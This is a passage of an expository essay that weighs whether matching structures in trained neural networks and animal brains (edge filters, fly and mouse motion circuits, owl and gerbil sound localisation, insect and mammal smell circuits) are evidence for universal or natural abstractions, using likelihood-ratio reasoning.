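# Brain-like structures in trained networks as evidence for universal or natural abstractions

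## What is claimed, and how resemblance can count as evidence

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units connected by weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Nobody decides in advance what each unit will respond to. Yet researchers who look inside trained networks sometimes find structures that neuroscientists had already found in animals.

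The best-known example is the oriented edge filter. In an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs into categories, many units in the first layer become active only where light meets dark along a line at one particular angle. The weights of such a unit form a Gabor filter, a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades towards its rim. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, treat it as common knowledge that vision models learn these filters from natural images. *A theory of the brain*, which gathers findings on single neurons, reports similar edge-shaped response patterns in monkey primary visual cortex (V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes). *Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex* reports that, in one upper layer of mouse V1, about three quarters of the neurons that respond most strongly to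 a particular angle behave like the "simple cells" of cats and monkeys, and that a slightly lopsided Gabor filter describes what they respond to.

A mouse, a monkey and a computer program all begin processing images in roughly the same way, with filters that detect edges. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that the world favours certain ways of describing it, that very different learners will find them, and that AI systems may therefore come to share many human concepts. If they are right, people should find it easier to understand what such systems have learned and to specify what they want from them. But inferring shared concepts from shared edge filters is a large step, and the researchers who take it do not all make the same claim.

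### Three hypotheses

The most ambitious version comes from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, whose *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) starts from physics rather than brains. A gear contains a vast number of jostling atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. Similarly, when balls bounce around in a closed box, any small uncertainty about their positions grows with every collision, until only the quantities that physics conserves remain predictable: the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. The ideal gas law uses such quantities.

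An abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, is a short summary of a system that keeps everything relevant far away from it. Write x for the full state of the system, y for the state of something distant, and s(x) for the summary. The summary is a good one if

P(y | x) = P(y | s(x)),

that is, if someone who already has the summary would predict y no better after learning where every atom is.

The natural abstraction hypothesis makes three claims about such summaries. *Abstractability* is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system itself is enough. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, such as trees and cars. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same summaries. Wentworth proposed a different test for each. The test for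 abstractability is to simulate something realistic in detail and measure how much information survives at a distance. The test for human-compatibility is to see whether people recognise what survives. The test for convergence is to train learners in a simulated world whose abstractions the experimenter already knows, then look for those abstractions inside the learners. In 2021 he thought that the field still lacked the tools for any of these tests. In a set of slides, he also argues indirectly that something like the hypothesis must hold fairly often, or science would not work.

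These claims can fail separately. The world might compress well even if humans divide it up in a narrow way that suits primates. A resemblance between a network and a brain is mostly evidence about convergence. It is evidence about human-compatibility only if the shared structure is a human concept, which an edge filter is not.

The universality hypothesis makes the more modest claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed it while studying what individual units in image networks do and how the connections between them do it. A feature here is a property of the input that a unit or combination of units responds to, and a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. The idea already had a history under the name "convergent learning", which *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026)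 traces to work by Li and colleagues in 2015. Olah and colleagues called their claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal, since it consisted of a couple of low-level features that appeared in several network designs and on two image collections. They suspected that the hypothesis was true but could not tell whether those features were typical or exceptional.

If universality holds in a strong form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it on each new model. If it mostly fails, they would have to study a handful of important models one by one, and their findings could become outdated as those models change.

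The Platonic representation hypothesis is the newest of the three, and it concerns whole models instead of single units. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), a few earlier studies had found that more powerful models resembled each other more than weak ones did. A 2021 paper called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes that networks with different designs, training goals and even kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks are recovering the reality that casts them.

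Huh and colleagues offer one mathematical candidate for what "a statistical model of reality" might be. Suppose that the world is a sequence of events, and that a camera and a writer each record every event in a one-to-one way, so that no two events ever look or read alike. Now train a network to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. The network does best when the similarity it assigns to two observations a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

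PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur near each other. If each makes up 1 per cent of observations, chance would pair them 0.01 per cent of the time. If they in fact make up 0.1 per cent of the pairs, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is log 10; if only chance brings them together, it is zero. One-to-one recording leaves these probabilities the same for pictures as for words. Hence a network that has only seen and a network that has only read end up with the same table of similarities.

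Real recordings leave out information. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, and no photograph can express a belief in the freedom of speech. The paper acknowledges that its derivation strictly covers only the idealised case, and suggests that in general two models can align only as far as their inputs share information.

Critics sometimes treat the three hypotheses as one. *An Ontology of Representations*, for example, attributes to all three the optimistic belief that nature has joints and that any capable predictor must discover them. That is fair to Wentworth and to Huh and colleagues, but less fair to Olah and colleagues, whose claim would still be true if every shared feature were a by-product of similar training on similar photographs. The proposed causes also differ. Wentworth argues that physical processes erase most detail before it can reach any observer. Huh and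 colleagues mainly cite properties of the learners: few representations serve many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a weak reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models share a statistical model of whatever produced their observations, from a strong reading, in which they recover the structure of reality itself. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to.

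One can also accept that learners converge on similar abstractions while doubting that those abstractions are natural. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes this position, using an analogy from biology. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both must move fast through water, but the shape also depends on having a spine. Squid hunt in the same water without a spine and look nothing like either. Learners under similar pressures may likewise settle on similar abstractions that would disappear if the architecture or training changed. One reader replied beneath the essay that these pressures are close to universal, since every learner has to predict well with limited time and memory. If those pressures are enough to produce convergence, "convergent" and "natural" mean nearly the same thing. The terms differ if convergence also requires similar eyes, similar bodies or training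 data from the same internet. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) builds on that possibility and proposes that systems match where their ecological constraints overlap.

### Four things that can match

"The network resembles the brain" can mean that the wiring is alike, that the features are alike, that the two treat the same inputs as similar, or that they share concepts. People easily switch between these meanings.

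The mouse shows how little a shared feature reveals about wiring, meaning which units connect to which and how strongly. In cats and monkeys, neurons that prefer similar angles sit together and form an orderly map across V1, but mice have no such map. Pattadkal, Mato and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Orientation Selectivity from Random Networks in Mouse Visual Cortex*, built a model with random connections, and its neurons still became selective for orientation in a way that matched experiments. The model also implied that a mouse neuron's preferred angle should shift with the fineness of the stripes, and they found signs of that shift in living mice. But mouse wiring may be less random than this suggests. Tring, Duan and Ringach (2022), in *ON/OFF domains shape receptive field structure in mouse visual cortex*, found that mouse V1 is divided into patches that favour either brightening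 or darkening, an arrangement also seen in other mammals that could serve as a scaffold for orientation tuning. Edge-sensitive neurons are compatible with both random and more ordered wiring, so their presence alone doesn't show which kind a brain has.

Two units in different networks can have highly correlated activity over thousands of photographs and still respond to different things. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies, which will be highly correlated because most pictures with a lot of fur are pictures of animals. Researchers must therefore test each unit with images that separate fur from dogs before concluding that the two networks share a feature. To show that the networks share a circuit, they must find matching features in several successive layers and the same pattern of weights between them.

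Representational geometry ignores individual units altogether. Let f(x) be the list of activity values that a network produces for input x. The similarity of two inputs is then the inner product

K(x, x′) = ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩,

and the geometry is the whole table of such similarities. This is the level at which Huh and colleagues work. Their measure takes an input, lists its k nearest neighbours in one model and in the other, and counts the overlap; if k is 10 and three neighbours appear on both lists, the score for that input is 0.3. Now rotate every activity pattern in one network by the same rotation Q. Since ⟨Qf(x), Qf(x′)⟩ = ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩, the geometry stays exactly as it was, while each unit now responds to a blend of what several units responded to before. Two systems can therefore have identical geometry and not one matching unit. They can also share a perfect edge detector and disagree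 about nearly everything else.

A concept requires still more. It is an internal variable that stands for a kind of thing or a property, and that the system uses across many inputs and tasks. Agreement on ordinary cases does not establish one. Image classifiers and people both call an apple an apple, but *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* recounts that a barely visible change to a photograph of one can make a standard classifier confidently report a toaster. Whatever variable the classifier was using, it did not apply to the same set of images as the human one.

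### Efficient coding

The edge filters have a well-developed explanation that needs no claim about concepts. It rests on efficient coding, the principle that sensory systems carry as much information as possible with limited resources, such as the energy neurons use for every signal. Natural images are repetitive. Neighbouring points on a wall or in a clear sky have nearly the same brightness, so signalling each one separately would be mostly redundant. Brightness changes mainly at borders, and most borders are nearly straight over a small patch, so a set of filters tuned to lines at different angles can describe the patch with only a few active units. Bosch and colleagues cite this as the classic account of why humans, mice and computer models all have oriented edge detectors, which are optimal for decomposing natural images under energy constraints. Huh and colleagues apply a similar idea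 to brains and machines generally, citing Barlow (1961) and Olshausen and Field (1997). An image classifier has no metabolic energy to save, so its economy presumably comes from elsewhere, perhaps from the limited number of units or from training methods that penalise large weights. The explanation requires images with the statistics of natural scenes and some limit on resources. It leaves open whether edges belong to the best description of the world for any other purpose.

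### How far a match should move anyone

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it was more probable under that hypothesis than under the alternatives. In odds form:

new odds = old odds × P(match | hypothesis) / P(match | rival).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, using illustrative figures that nobody has measured, that a match between a network and a brain has probability 0.9 if some hypothesis of convergence is true and 0.6 if a more mundane rival is true. The ratio is 1.5. Someone who began at even odds would move to 3 to 2, or from 50 to 60 per cent in favour of convergence. The match changes their opinion only a little, even though it was very likely under convergence, because it was also fairly likely under the rival.

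Ten networks trained on the same photographs by the same method are not ten independent observations. Once one of them turns out to have edge filters, we should expect them in the other nine under either hypothesis. Suppose each further match has probability 0.98 under the hypothesis and 0.95 under the rival, given the matches already seen. Then the nine extra networks together contribute a factor of about 1.3, and all ten raise the odds by a factor of about 2. If the ten matches were independent, they would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which would take a neutral reader past 98 per cent.

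A failure to find a match is stronger evidence here than a match. With the original figures, the probability of *no* match is 0.1 under the hypothesis and 0.4 under the rival, so one independent failure divides the odds in favor of the hypothesis by four, and it takes four independent matches to offset that. If researchers publish four matches but not one failure, the published results seem to favor the hypothesis by a factor of about five, even though all five results together provide roughly no evidence.

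A match between networks and brains is strong evidence for universality if the rival hypothesis makes it improbable. Olah and colleagues suggest that it would be extremely strong evidence if someone first found an unfamiliar feature in artificial networks and neuroscientists then looked for it in brains and found it. Even if such a discovery had only a one-in-two chance under universality, a one-in-twenty chance under the rival would mean that the discovery multiplied the odds in favor of universality by ten. Trends can also provide some evidence of this kind. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons that if the Platonic hypothesis is true and brains share the ideal representation, then models should match brain recordings better when they are larger, are trained more broadly or handle several kinds of input. The hypothesis could fail on any of these three predictions, whereas a bare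 resemblance tests only one.

By this standard, the edge filters provide very little evidence for universality. A rival hypothesis is that networks and brains share an early stage of vision and nothing deeper. Edge filters are almost certain under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

### What to ask of each case

This arithmetic suggests questions to ask about any reported resemblance, and the first is what matched. A claim about shared circuits needs evidence about weights or synapses, which a correlation between activity patterns doesn't provide. The method of comparison also matters. Researchers often fit an adjustable mapping from a network's activity to a brain's before they score the match, and Bosch and colleagues note that models with drastically different designs then predict neural data about equally well. If almost any model can score well on a test, a good score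 is weak evidence that a particular model resembles the brain.

Resemblance is also weaker evidence when the systems being compared are not independent. The mouse and the monkey both inherited a visual cortex from a common mammalian ancestor, so their agreement may be homology (similarity through descent) rather than two separate discoveries of the same solution. Networks have no such ancestor, but people design them, and Huh and colleagues list among the limits of their own argument that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance. Networks are not fully independent of one another either. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count universal phenomena among the signs that such a theory is emerging, but they also observe that these phenomena have appeared increasingly often as the field has converged on best practices.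 The similarities between networks could therefore come from shared methods rather than from the structure of the world.

A large number of models can hide a small sample of brains. In *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues compared 630 AI models with brain scans from four people. Those scans are plenty for comparing the models with each other, but four people are a small sample of brains. Any peculiarity of those brains, or of the pictures the people were looking at, would affect all 630 comparisons.

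The strength of the evidence also depends on what else could have produced the match, and how probable that alternative made it. The alternative is sometimes efficient coding, common descent, or data that humans selected and described. It may sometimes be chance, since *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises the possibility that part of the alignment between models reflects an expanding space of possible spurious correlations.

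Finally, the strength of the evidence depends on whether researchers also reported mismatches. The Anna Karenina scenario makes mismatches easy to dismiss. If all well-performing systems are alike and each poor one is poor in its own way, a proponent can attribute any mismatch to a poor system, so none would count against the hypothesis. To avoid this, researchers have to say beforehand which systems should match and in what respect.

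Edge filters differ across species in ways the standard account omits. Imaging studies find that only about half the neurons in mouse V1 respond to striped test patterns, compared with nearly all of them in cats and primates. In *An Unexpected Dependence of Cortical Depth in Shaping Neural Responsiveness and Selectivity*, O'Herron, Levy and colleagues (2020) found that the responsive share in mice nearly doubles between upper layer 2 and layer 4, reaching about the level of other species. Whether a laboratory reports a match between species can therefore depend on the depth at which it records. Kuo, Gardner and Merriam (2025) point out in *Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity* that mice also have orientation-selective neurons in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, while primates commonly do not, a difference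 that comparisons limited to visual cortex would miss.

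## Motion detection and sound localisation in distant animal lineages

Comparing flies with mice is more useful than comparing mice with monkeys, because mice and monkeys inherited their visual cortex from a common ancestor. The fly and mouse lineages separated about 550 million years ago, and their last common ancestor probably had only very simple eyes. If flies and mice now use the same circuit to see motion, it may have evolved separately in each lineage.

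### Inherited once or evolved twice

In convergent evolution, separate lineages arrive at similar structures independently. Only these independent origins count as new trials, so a circuit that arose once and now exists in thousands of species counts as one. Its survival shows that it works well enough to keep, but a circuit may also survive because too much else in the brain depends on it.

To tell convergence from homology, biologists place a trait on the family tree and check whether the species in between also have it. They also check whether the two structures grow from the same embryonic tissue and compare which genes are active in their cells. Quirks that serve no purpose are useful evidence too, since two lineages are unlikely to evolve the same one independently. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, both have a lens that focuses an image onto a retina, but in vertebrates the light-sensitive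 cells point away from the lens and sit behind several layers of other cells. Cisek and Hayden (2022), in *Neuroscience needs evolution*, attribute this to the way the embryo folds. When the nervous system of our distant ancestors rolled up into a tube, the light-sensitive cells ended up facing inward. This did no harm in a small transparent animal, and later vertebrates could not reverse it without ruining the rest of the eye's development. Octopus embryos form no such tube, and their light-sensitive cells face outward.

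Structures that evolved separately can still use genes inherited from a common ancestor, which biologists call deep homology. In *Induction of Ectopic Eyes by Targeted Expression of the eyeless Gene in Drosophila* (1995), Halder, Callaerts and Gehring activated a mouse gene, Pax6, in a part of a developing fly that would not normally form an eye. An extra eye grew there, with the facets of a fly's eye. The common ancestor of flies and mice apparently passed on this genetic switch, and each lineage evolved its own kind of eye controlled by it. Flies and mice may therefore count as two independent cases of eye evolution, although their shared switch counts as only one.

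### How flies and mice detect motion

A single light-sensitive cell registers change at only one point, and that change is the same whether an edge arrives from the left or the right, so the cell's signal alone can't indicate the direction of motion. *Common circuit design in fly and mammalian motion vision* (Borst and Helmstaedter, 2015) compares the circuits that detect direction in flies and mammals and identifies three matching steps.

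The circuit first splits the signal into an ON pathway, which carries increases in brightness, and an OFF pathway, which carries decreases. In both animals, this split occurs one synapse after the light-sensitive cells.

Within each pathway, the circuit then compares neighbouring points with a delay. Take two points, A and B, separated by an angle L, and suppose that the signal from A reaches the comparing cell late, by a time τ. An edge moving from A to B at speed v needs a time L/v to get there. If L/v equals τ, the late signal from A and the fresh signal from B arrive together, and a cell that multiplies them,

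R(t) = A(t − τ) × B(t),

responds strongly. When the edge moves from B to A, the two signals miss each other by L/v + τ and the product stays near zero. Neighbouring points in a fruit fly's eye are about 4.6 degrees apart. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, a round figure chosen for illustration, the cell would respond best to an edge crossing 92 degrees per second, and the signals from an edge going the other way at that speed would arrive a tenth of a second apart.

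Hassenstein and Reichardt proposed a model of motion detection in 1956 after studying a beetle. Barlow and Levick proposed a variant in 1965 for the rabbit's retina, in which one signal is delayed and cancels the other, so the cell doesn't fire when something moves opposite to the direction the cell detects. *Visual Circuits for Direction Selectivity* (Mauss, Vlasits and colleagues, 2017) describes both as delay-and-compare models.

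Finally, the two pathways merge again into four groups of cells, one each for motion to the left, to the right, up and down. In the fly, T4 cells make the comparison in the ON pathway and T5 cells make it in the OFF pathway. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* describes four subtypes of each, one per direction, which send their output to four separate layers, where large cells collect the signals. In the mouse, starburst amacrine cells make the comparison. These are flat cells in the retina whose branches radiate from the centre. Each branch responds most to motion from the centre towards its own tip, and it inhibits the ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain. A given ganglion cell receives this inhibition mainly from branches that point one way, so it is silenced by motion in that direction and fires in response to motion in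 the opposite direction.

### Where the match stops

The delay comes from different places in the two animals. In the fly, T4 and T5 receive input from several types of cell, some faster than others, and direction selectivity generally weakens when researchers silence these inputs. In the mouse, the delay seems to arise within the branch of the starburst cell. A signal takes time to travel along the thin branch, so inputs that arrive in sequence from the cell body towards the tip add up near the tip, where the branch releases its transmitter.

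In 2014 Kim and colleagues used a wiring reconstruction to propose that, in the mouse, slower cells contact the starburst branch near its centre and faster ones contact it farther out. The mouse would then get its delay from different input cells, as the fly does. But a later reconstruction cast doubt on that arrangement, and two sets of recordings showed no difference in the timing of the inputs. Mauss and colleagues therefore consider the proposal less likely.

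The animals also combine the signals in different places. In the fly, a single T4 cell both enhances signals for motion in its preferred direction and suppresses those for motion in the opposite direction. In the mouse, the starburst cell's branch mostly enhances signals, and much of the suppression happens in the next cell. According to the Max Planck Society's *Surprising similarity in fly and mouse motion vision*, the parallels end after the ON and OFF signals merge. The mouse sends motion signals from small patches of the visual field to higher brain regions, while the fly pools them over large areas in neurons that can steer its flight.

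Even the four directions need a qualification. *Populations of local direction–selective cells encode global motion patterns generated by self-motion* reports that local motion detectors in flies and mice encode the motion patterns produced by the animal's own movement, but that these patterns differ in number and direction between the two. The paper suggests that flying animals need more axes than walking ones.

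The circuits share an algorithm and a broad layout but differ in their cells and biophysics. These differences don't prove that the circuits evolved separately, because such machinery also changes within a lineage. Mice and rabbits both have starburst cells, but excitatory inputs reach only the inner part of each branch in the mouse and the whole branch in the rabbit. Simulations suggest that both arrangements work, and that each suits the speeds at which images cross an eye of that size. Zebrafish have starburst cells too, so the cell type is at least 400 million years old. But Yoshimatsu and Baden (2024), in *New twists in the evolution of retinal direction selectivity*, point out that the fish's cells showed only weak selectivity for direction. Unless technical limits explain that result, zebrafish must detect motion mainly by some other means, and mammals may have adapted an existing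 cell type for this purpose.

Biologists still disagree about how to classify the fly–mouse match. Mauss and colleagues read the shared mechanisms as convergent solutions. Keifer and Summers (2016), in *Putting the “Biology” Back into “Neurobiology”*, discuss the match under deep homology and treat it as a conserved design. The Max Planck Society leaves both possibilities open. Separate origin seems more likely to me than inheritance, but a wiring diagram can't settle the question, since fish, the obvious place to look for an intermediate, may not use the mammalian circuit at all.

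The best argument that motion circuits evolved separately in these lineages is that their common ancestor had simple eyes, which would have given an elaborate motion circuit little visual information to use. The fly's two motion pathways don't count as separate origins. Shinomiya, Takemura and colleagues (2015), in *A common evolutionary origin for the ON- and OFF-edge motion detection pathways*, argue that the T4 and T5 circuits descend from a single earlier one.

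### Locating a sound: one task, two solutions

Birds and mammals both work out where a sound comes from partly by timing its arrival at the two ears. If the ears are a distance d apart and the source lies at an angle θ from straight ahead, the sound reaches the far ear later by roughly

ITD = d sin θ / c,

where c is the speed of sound and ITD stands for interaural time difference. For ears 5 centimetres apart and a source 30 degrees to one side, the gap is about 73 microseconds, less than a tenth of the length of a typical nerve impulse. Eardrums evolved separately in the ancestors of birds and mammals, so the circuits that measure such small gaps probably did as well.

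The barn owl's circuit closely follows a design that the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed in 1948. In this design, each neuron in a row fires most when signals from the two ears arrive together. Nerve fibres from the left ear run along the row from one end and fibres from the right ear run from the other, so each neuron receives its two signals with a different pair of delays. A sound from the right reaches the right ear first, and the neuron that fires most is the one whose fibre from the right ear is longer by just enough to cancel that head start. Its position therefore indicates the direction of the sound. In *A circuit for detection of interaural time differences in the brain stem of the barn owl* (1990), Carr and Konishi reported finding such delay lines in the owl's brainstem.

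Small mammals do not seem to have this map. In *A neural code for low-frequency sound localization in mammals* (2001), McAlpine, Jiang and Palmer found that many neurons in guinea pigs respond most to time differences between the ears that are larger than the animal's head can produce. The preferred difference was often about an eighth of a cycle of the sound wave. At 500 hertz that is 250 microseconds, while a gerbil's head produces at most about 130. The peak response of such a neuron cannot mark a location on a map, but its firing rate changes steeply across the range the animal hears. On the population-rate account, the brain compares the overall activity of two broadly tuned groups of neurons, one in each hemisphere. Brand, Behrend and colleagues supported this account with recordings from gerbils in *Precise inhibition is essential for microsecond interaural time difference coding*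 (2002). When they blocked inhibition with a drug, the preferred differences moved towards zero, which suggested that precisely timed inhibition creates the delay behind this tuning.

Both parts of the mammalian account are in dispute. Franken and colleagues also recorded from gerbils, and in *In vivo coincidence detection in mammalian sound localization generates phase delays* (2015) they traced the delay to the neuron's own electrical properties and its recent input, which existing models did not predict. In *Decoding neural responses to temporal cues for sound localization* (2013), Goodman, Benichoux and Brette questioned the comparison of the two hemispheres. In their simulations, summing the activity on each side lost too much information to locate sounds reliably amid noise and changing spectra. Decoders that used the differences between individual cells did much better. If the brain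 uses those differences, the mammalian code is more detailed than two totals, but it still differs from the owl's row of delay lines.

Harper and McAlpine suggested a way to reconcile the two designs in *Optimal neural population coding of an auditory spatial cue* (2004). They calculated that the most accurate tuning for naturally occurring time differences depends on head size and sound frequency. Small heads and low frequencies favour two groups of neurons tuned outside the natural range, while larger heads or higher frequencies favour neurons with tuning spread evenly across it, as in the owl. If they are right, each animal may have a good solution for its own circumstances, but the task alone doesn't determine that solution. This fits the Umwelt representation hypothesis better than the idea of one best circuit.

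Birds and mammals compute the same quantity to judge a sound's horizontal direction, though they encode it differently. The shared quantity matters more for Wentworth's hypothesis than the difference in encoding, because a summary can be natural without every brain storing it in the same format. It is still weak evidence, since an animal with two ears has few other cues to that direction.

### Bird brains and octopus brains

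The cases so far concern early sensory processing. Among structures closer to thought, the most studied comparison is between the mammalian neocortex and the bird's pallium, the corresponding upper part of the forebrain. The neocortex is a sheet of six layers, while most neurons in the bird's pallium sit in clusters. In the 1960s Harvey Karten noticed that the two contain similar circuits. In the bird's auditory region, one group of cells receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain, and passes them to two other groups, much as the middle layer of neocortex passes signals to the layers above and below. Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit. Luis Puelles compared embryos and concluded the opposite, because the two structures grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate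 Animals* (2025) recounts how the two camps disagreed for decades, each keeping to its own method.

Bosman and Aboitiz (2015), in *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits*, already judged that the developmental evidence favoured convergence. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, published in *Science* in February 2025, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. They found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mice and reptiles, but that the excitatory neurons, which carry information through the pallium, differ much more. The University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals* lists only a few bird cell types with genetic profiles like those of mammals, including cells resembling those of the claustrum, a thin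 sheet beneath the cortex. In a companion paper published in *Science* the same month, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues found that the neurons at corresponding stages of the circuit form at different times and in different brain regions in chicks, geckos and mice.

This is good evidence that birds and mammals evolved similar sensory circuits separately, but they built them partly from the same inherited components, so the two cases are only partly independent. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* puts more emphasis on inheritance. It describes cell populations as deeply conserved even where the anatomy differs, and regards the conflict between models of forebrain evolution as unresolved. According to *Conscious birds*, the bird pallium has layers,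 columns and repeated circuits like those of neocortex only in its sensory areas. Birds can evidently count and identify objects without a cortex-like arrangement throughout the pallium.

The octopus is a more distant comparison. Its vertical lobe, which it needs to form long-term memories, resembles the insect mushroom body, a centre for learning. In both, input fibres connect to a much larger number of small cells, which pass signals forward to a small number of output cells. Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues reconstructed a small volume of the lobe and estimated that about 1.8 million input fibres feed some 22 million small cells of the most common type, or about twelve cells per fibre (*Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*, 2023).

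However, the small cells process their input differently. Farnworth and Montgomery (2024), in *Evolution of neural circuitry and cognition*, report that a fruit fly's equivalent, the Kenyon cell, connects to about six input neurons and needs several of them to fire at once, so it responds to combinations. The common type of octopus cell receives input from a single fibre, so it cannot detect combinations, and a much rarer type integrates inputs. The two circuits therefore match in fan-out but differ in what each cell computes. Ancestry also complicates the comparison between lineages. Farnworth and Montgomery think that mushroom bodies and the vertebrate cerebellum probably converged on a similar circuit, but they note that other researchers have proposed a deep genetic homology between mushroom bodies and the vertebrate pallium.

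### From "it recurs" to "it is optimal"

Borst told the Max Planck Society that, because the circuits in flies and mice match, he and Helmstaedter assume the circuit is the best possible way for neurons to compute the direction of motion, with the fewest cells and the greatest energy efficiency. The match alone cannot establish this, because it doesn't show how many cells a different circuit would have needed.

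There is at least one serious alternative to delay-and-compare. If a pattern of brightness I(x, t) moves at speed v without changing, then

v = −(∂I/∂t) / (∂I/∂x),

so a detector can divide the change in brightness over time by the change across space. Engineers have used such gradient methods on television images. The method yields the actual speed, whereas a delay-and-compare detector responds best at one speed and less on either side of it. But the division becomes unreliable where the image has little contrast. Potters and Bialek calculated in 1994 that the best detector should therefore behave like delay-and-compare when the signal is noisy and like a gradient detector when it is clean.

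Haag, Denk and Borst tested that prediction in *Fly motion vision is based on Reichardt detectors regardless of the signal-to-noise ratio* (2004). They showed moving stripes to flies over a wide range of brightness and contrast, and the responses fitted delay-and-compare throughout, so the fly did not switch. That counts against the claim that its circuit is optimal for accuracy, though the circuit could still be optimal once the cells and energy it needs are taken into account. Showing that would require building or simulating the rival circuits with realistic neurons and comparing how many cells and how much energy each one needs.

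Cisek and Hayden give a general reason for doubt. Natural selection can only choose among variations that an ancestor's development makes possible, and changes to early stages of development usually ruin the later ones. Their example is the back-to-front retina, which has persisted even in hawks and cats, whose eyesight is excellent. Biologists who looked only at vertebrates would have found this arrangement in every lineage and might have looked for its advantages. Constraints can also affect lineages that evolved a circuit separately. Fly and mouse circuits are both made of neurons, which leak current, fatigue and add up their inputs in similar ways. A circuit that is easy to make from neurons could therefore evolve many times without being the best one. Artificial networks have different parts, so a match between them and brains could rule out this explanation, which a match between two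 animals cannot do.

Researchers have also had far more opportunities to notice some matches than others. Keifer and Summers counted publications on the nervous system and found that about a third of those from 2015 used rodents, while fruit flies, zebrafish, reptiles and birds each accounted for less than 1 per cent of current research. Researchers who compare two well-studied circuits in a review will naturally focus on what the circuits share. Nobody has listed all the tasks that flies and mice both perform and recorded whether their circuits match on each, so nobody can calculate how often distant lineages converge, though the owl and gerbil cases suggest that the rate is well below one.

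### What wiring maps could settle

A connectome is a map of the synaptic connections in a brain or part of one. Barsotti, Correia and Cardona (2021), in *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics*, propose mapping many small species across the animal family tree. They would first compare close relatives, such as squid and octopus, to establish which circuits belong to a body plan and which are unique to one species. They would then compare body plans, and treat a circuit that these share but did not inherit from a common ancestor as a candidate for an optimal design. This would replace a handful of striking pairs with something closer to a survey, which would also record mismatches.

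Most of the comparative work remains to be done. When Barsotti and colleagues wrote, four species dominated neuroscience research (the nematode worm *C. elegans*, the fruit fly, the zebrafish and the mouse), and only the worm had a complete connectome. The FlyWire consortium published one for an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, but practical limits still restrict whole-brain mapping to samples of about a cubic millimetre. Barsotti and colleagues suggest mapping young pygmy squid, which already hunt for themselves when their brains are small enough to fit that limit. They presume that cephalopods detect motion with an equivalent of the Hassenstein–Reichardt scheme, which is a prediction about a third lineage, since no one has yet traced the circuit. Part of the fly–mouse pattern has already been found in octopuses. *Functional organization of visual responses in the octopus optic lobe* (2023),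 by Pungor and colleagues, reports separate responses to light and dark spots.

A wiring map would show whether squid compare neighbouring points and how many directions they distinguish, but not where the delay arises. In the mouse, the wiring of starburst cells had suggested a timing that recordings did not confirm.

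## Smell circuits in insects, mammals and trained networks

Artificial networks can help test whether fly and mouse circuits are alike only because both are made of neurons. The usual training method, gradient descent, adjusts each weight to reduce the network's errors and needs no genes, embryos or living cells. Two research groups have used procedures of this kind to determine the wiring of artificial smell networks, then compared the results with real animals.

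### The common plan

A smell usually consists of several kinds of molecule, called odorants. They bind to receptors, proteins on sensory neurons in the nose or antenna. In fruit flies and mice, most types of receptor respond to many odorants. Each sensory neuron carries only one type, out of about 50 in the fly and at least 1,000 in the mouse. All the neurons with the same type send their fibres to the same glomerulus, a small knot of brain tissue that takes input from no other type. *Convergent motifs of early olfactory processing are recapitulated by layer-wise efficient coding* (Fernández del Castillo, Pashakhanloo and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement canonical olfaction. It gives the brain something like a list with one entry per receptor type, and the pattern across the list identifies the smell.

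The case for separate origins is stronger for smell than for motion detection. Insect and mammal receptors come from different gene families. Insect receptors are channels that open when an odorant binds, while mammal receptors set off a chain of reactions inside the cell. Flies, mice and ants also use different molecular mechanisms to restrict each neuron to one receptor, which would be odd if they had all inherited the rule from a common ancestor.

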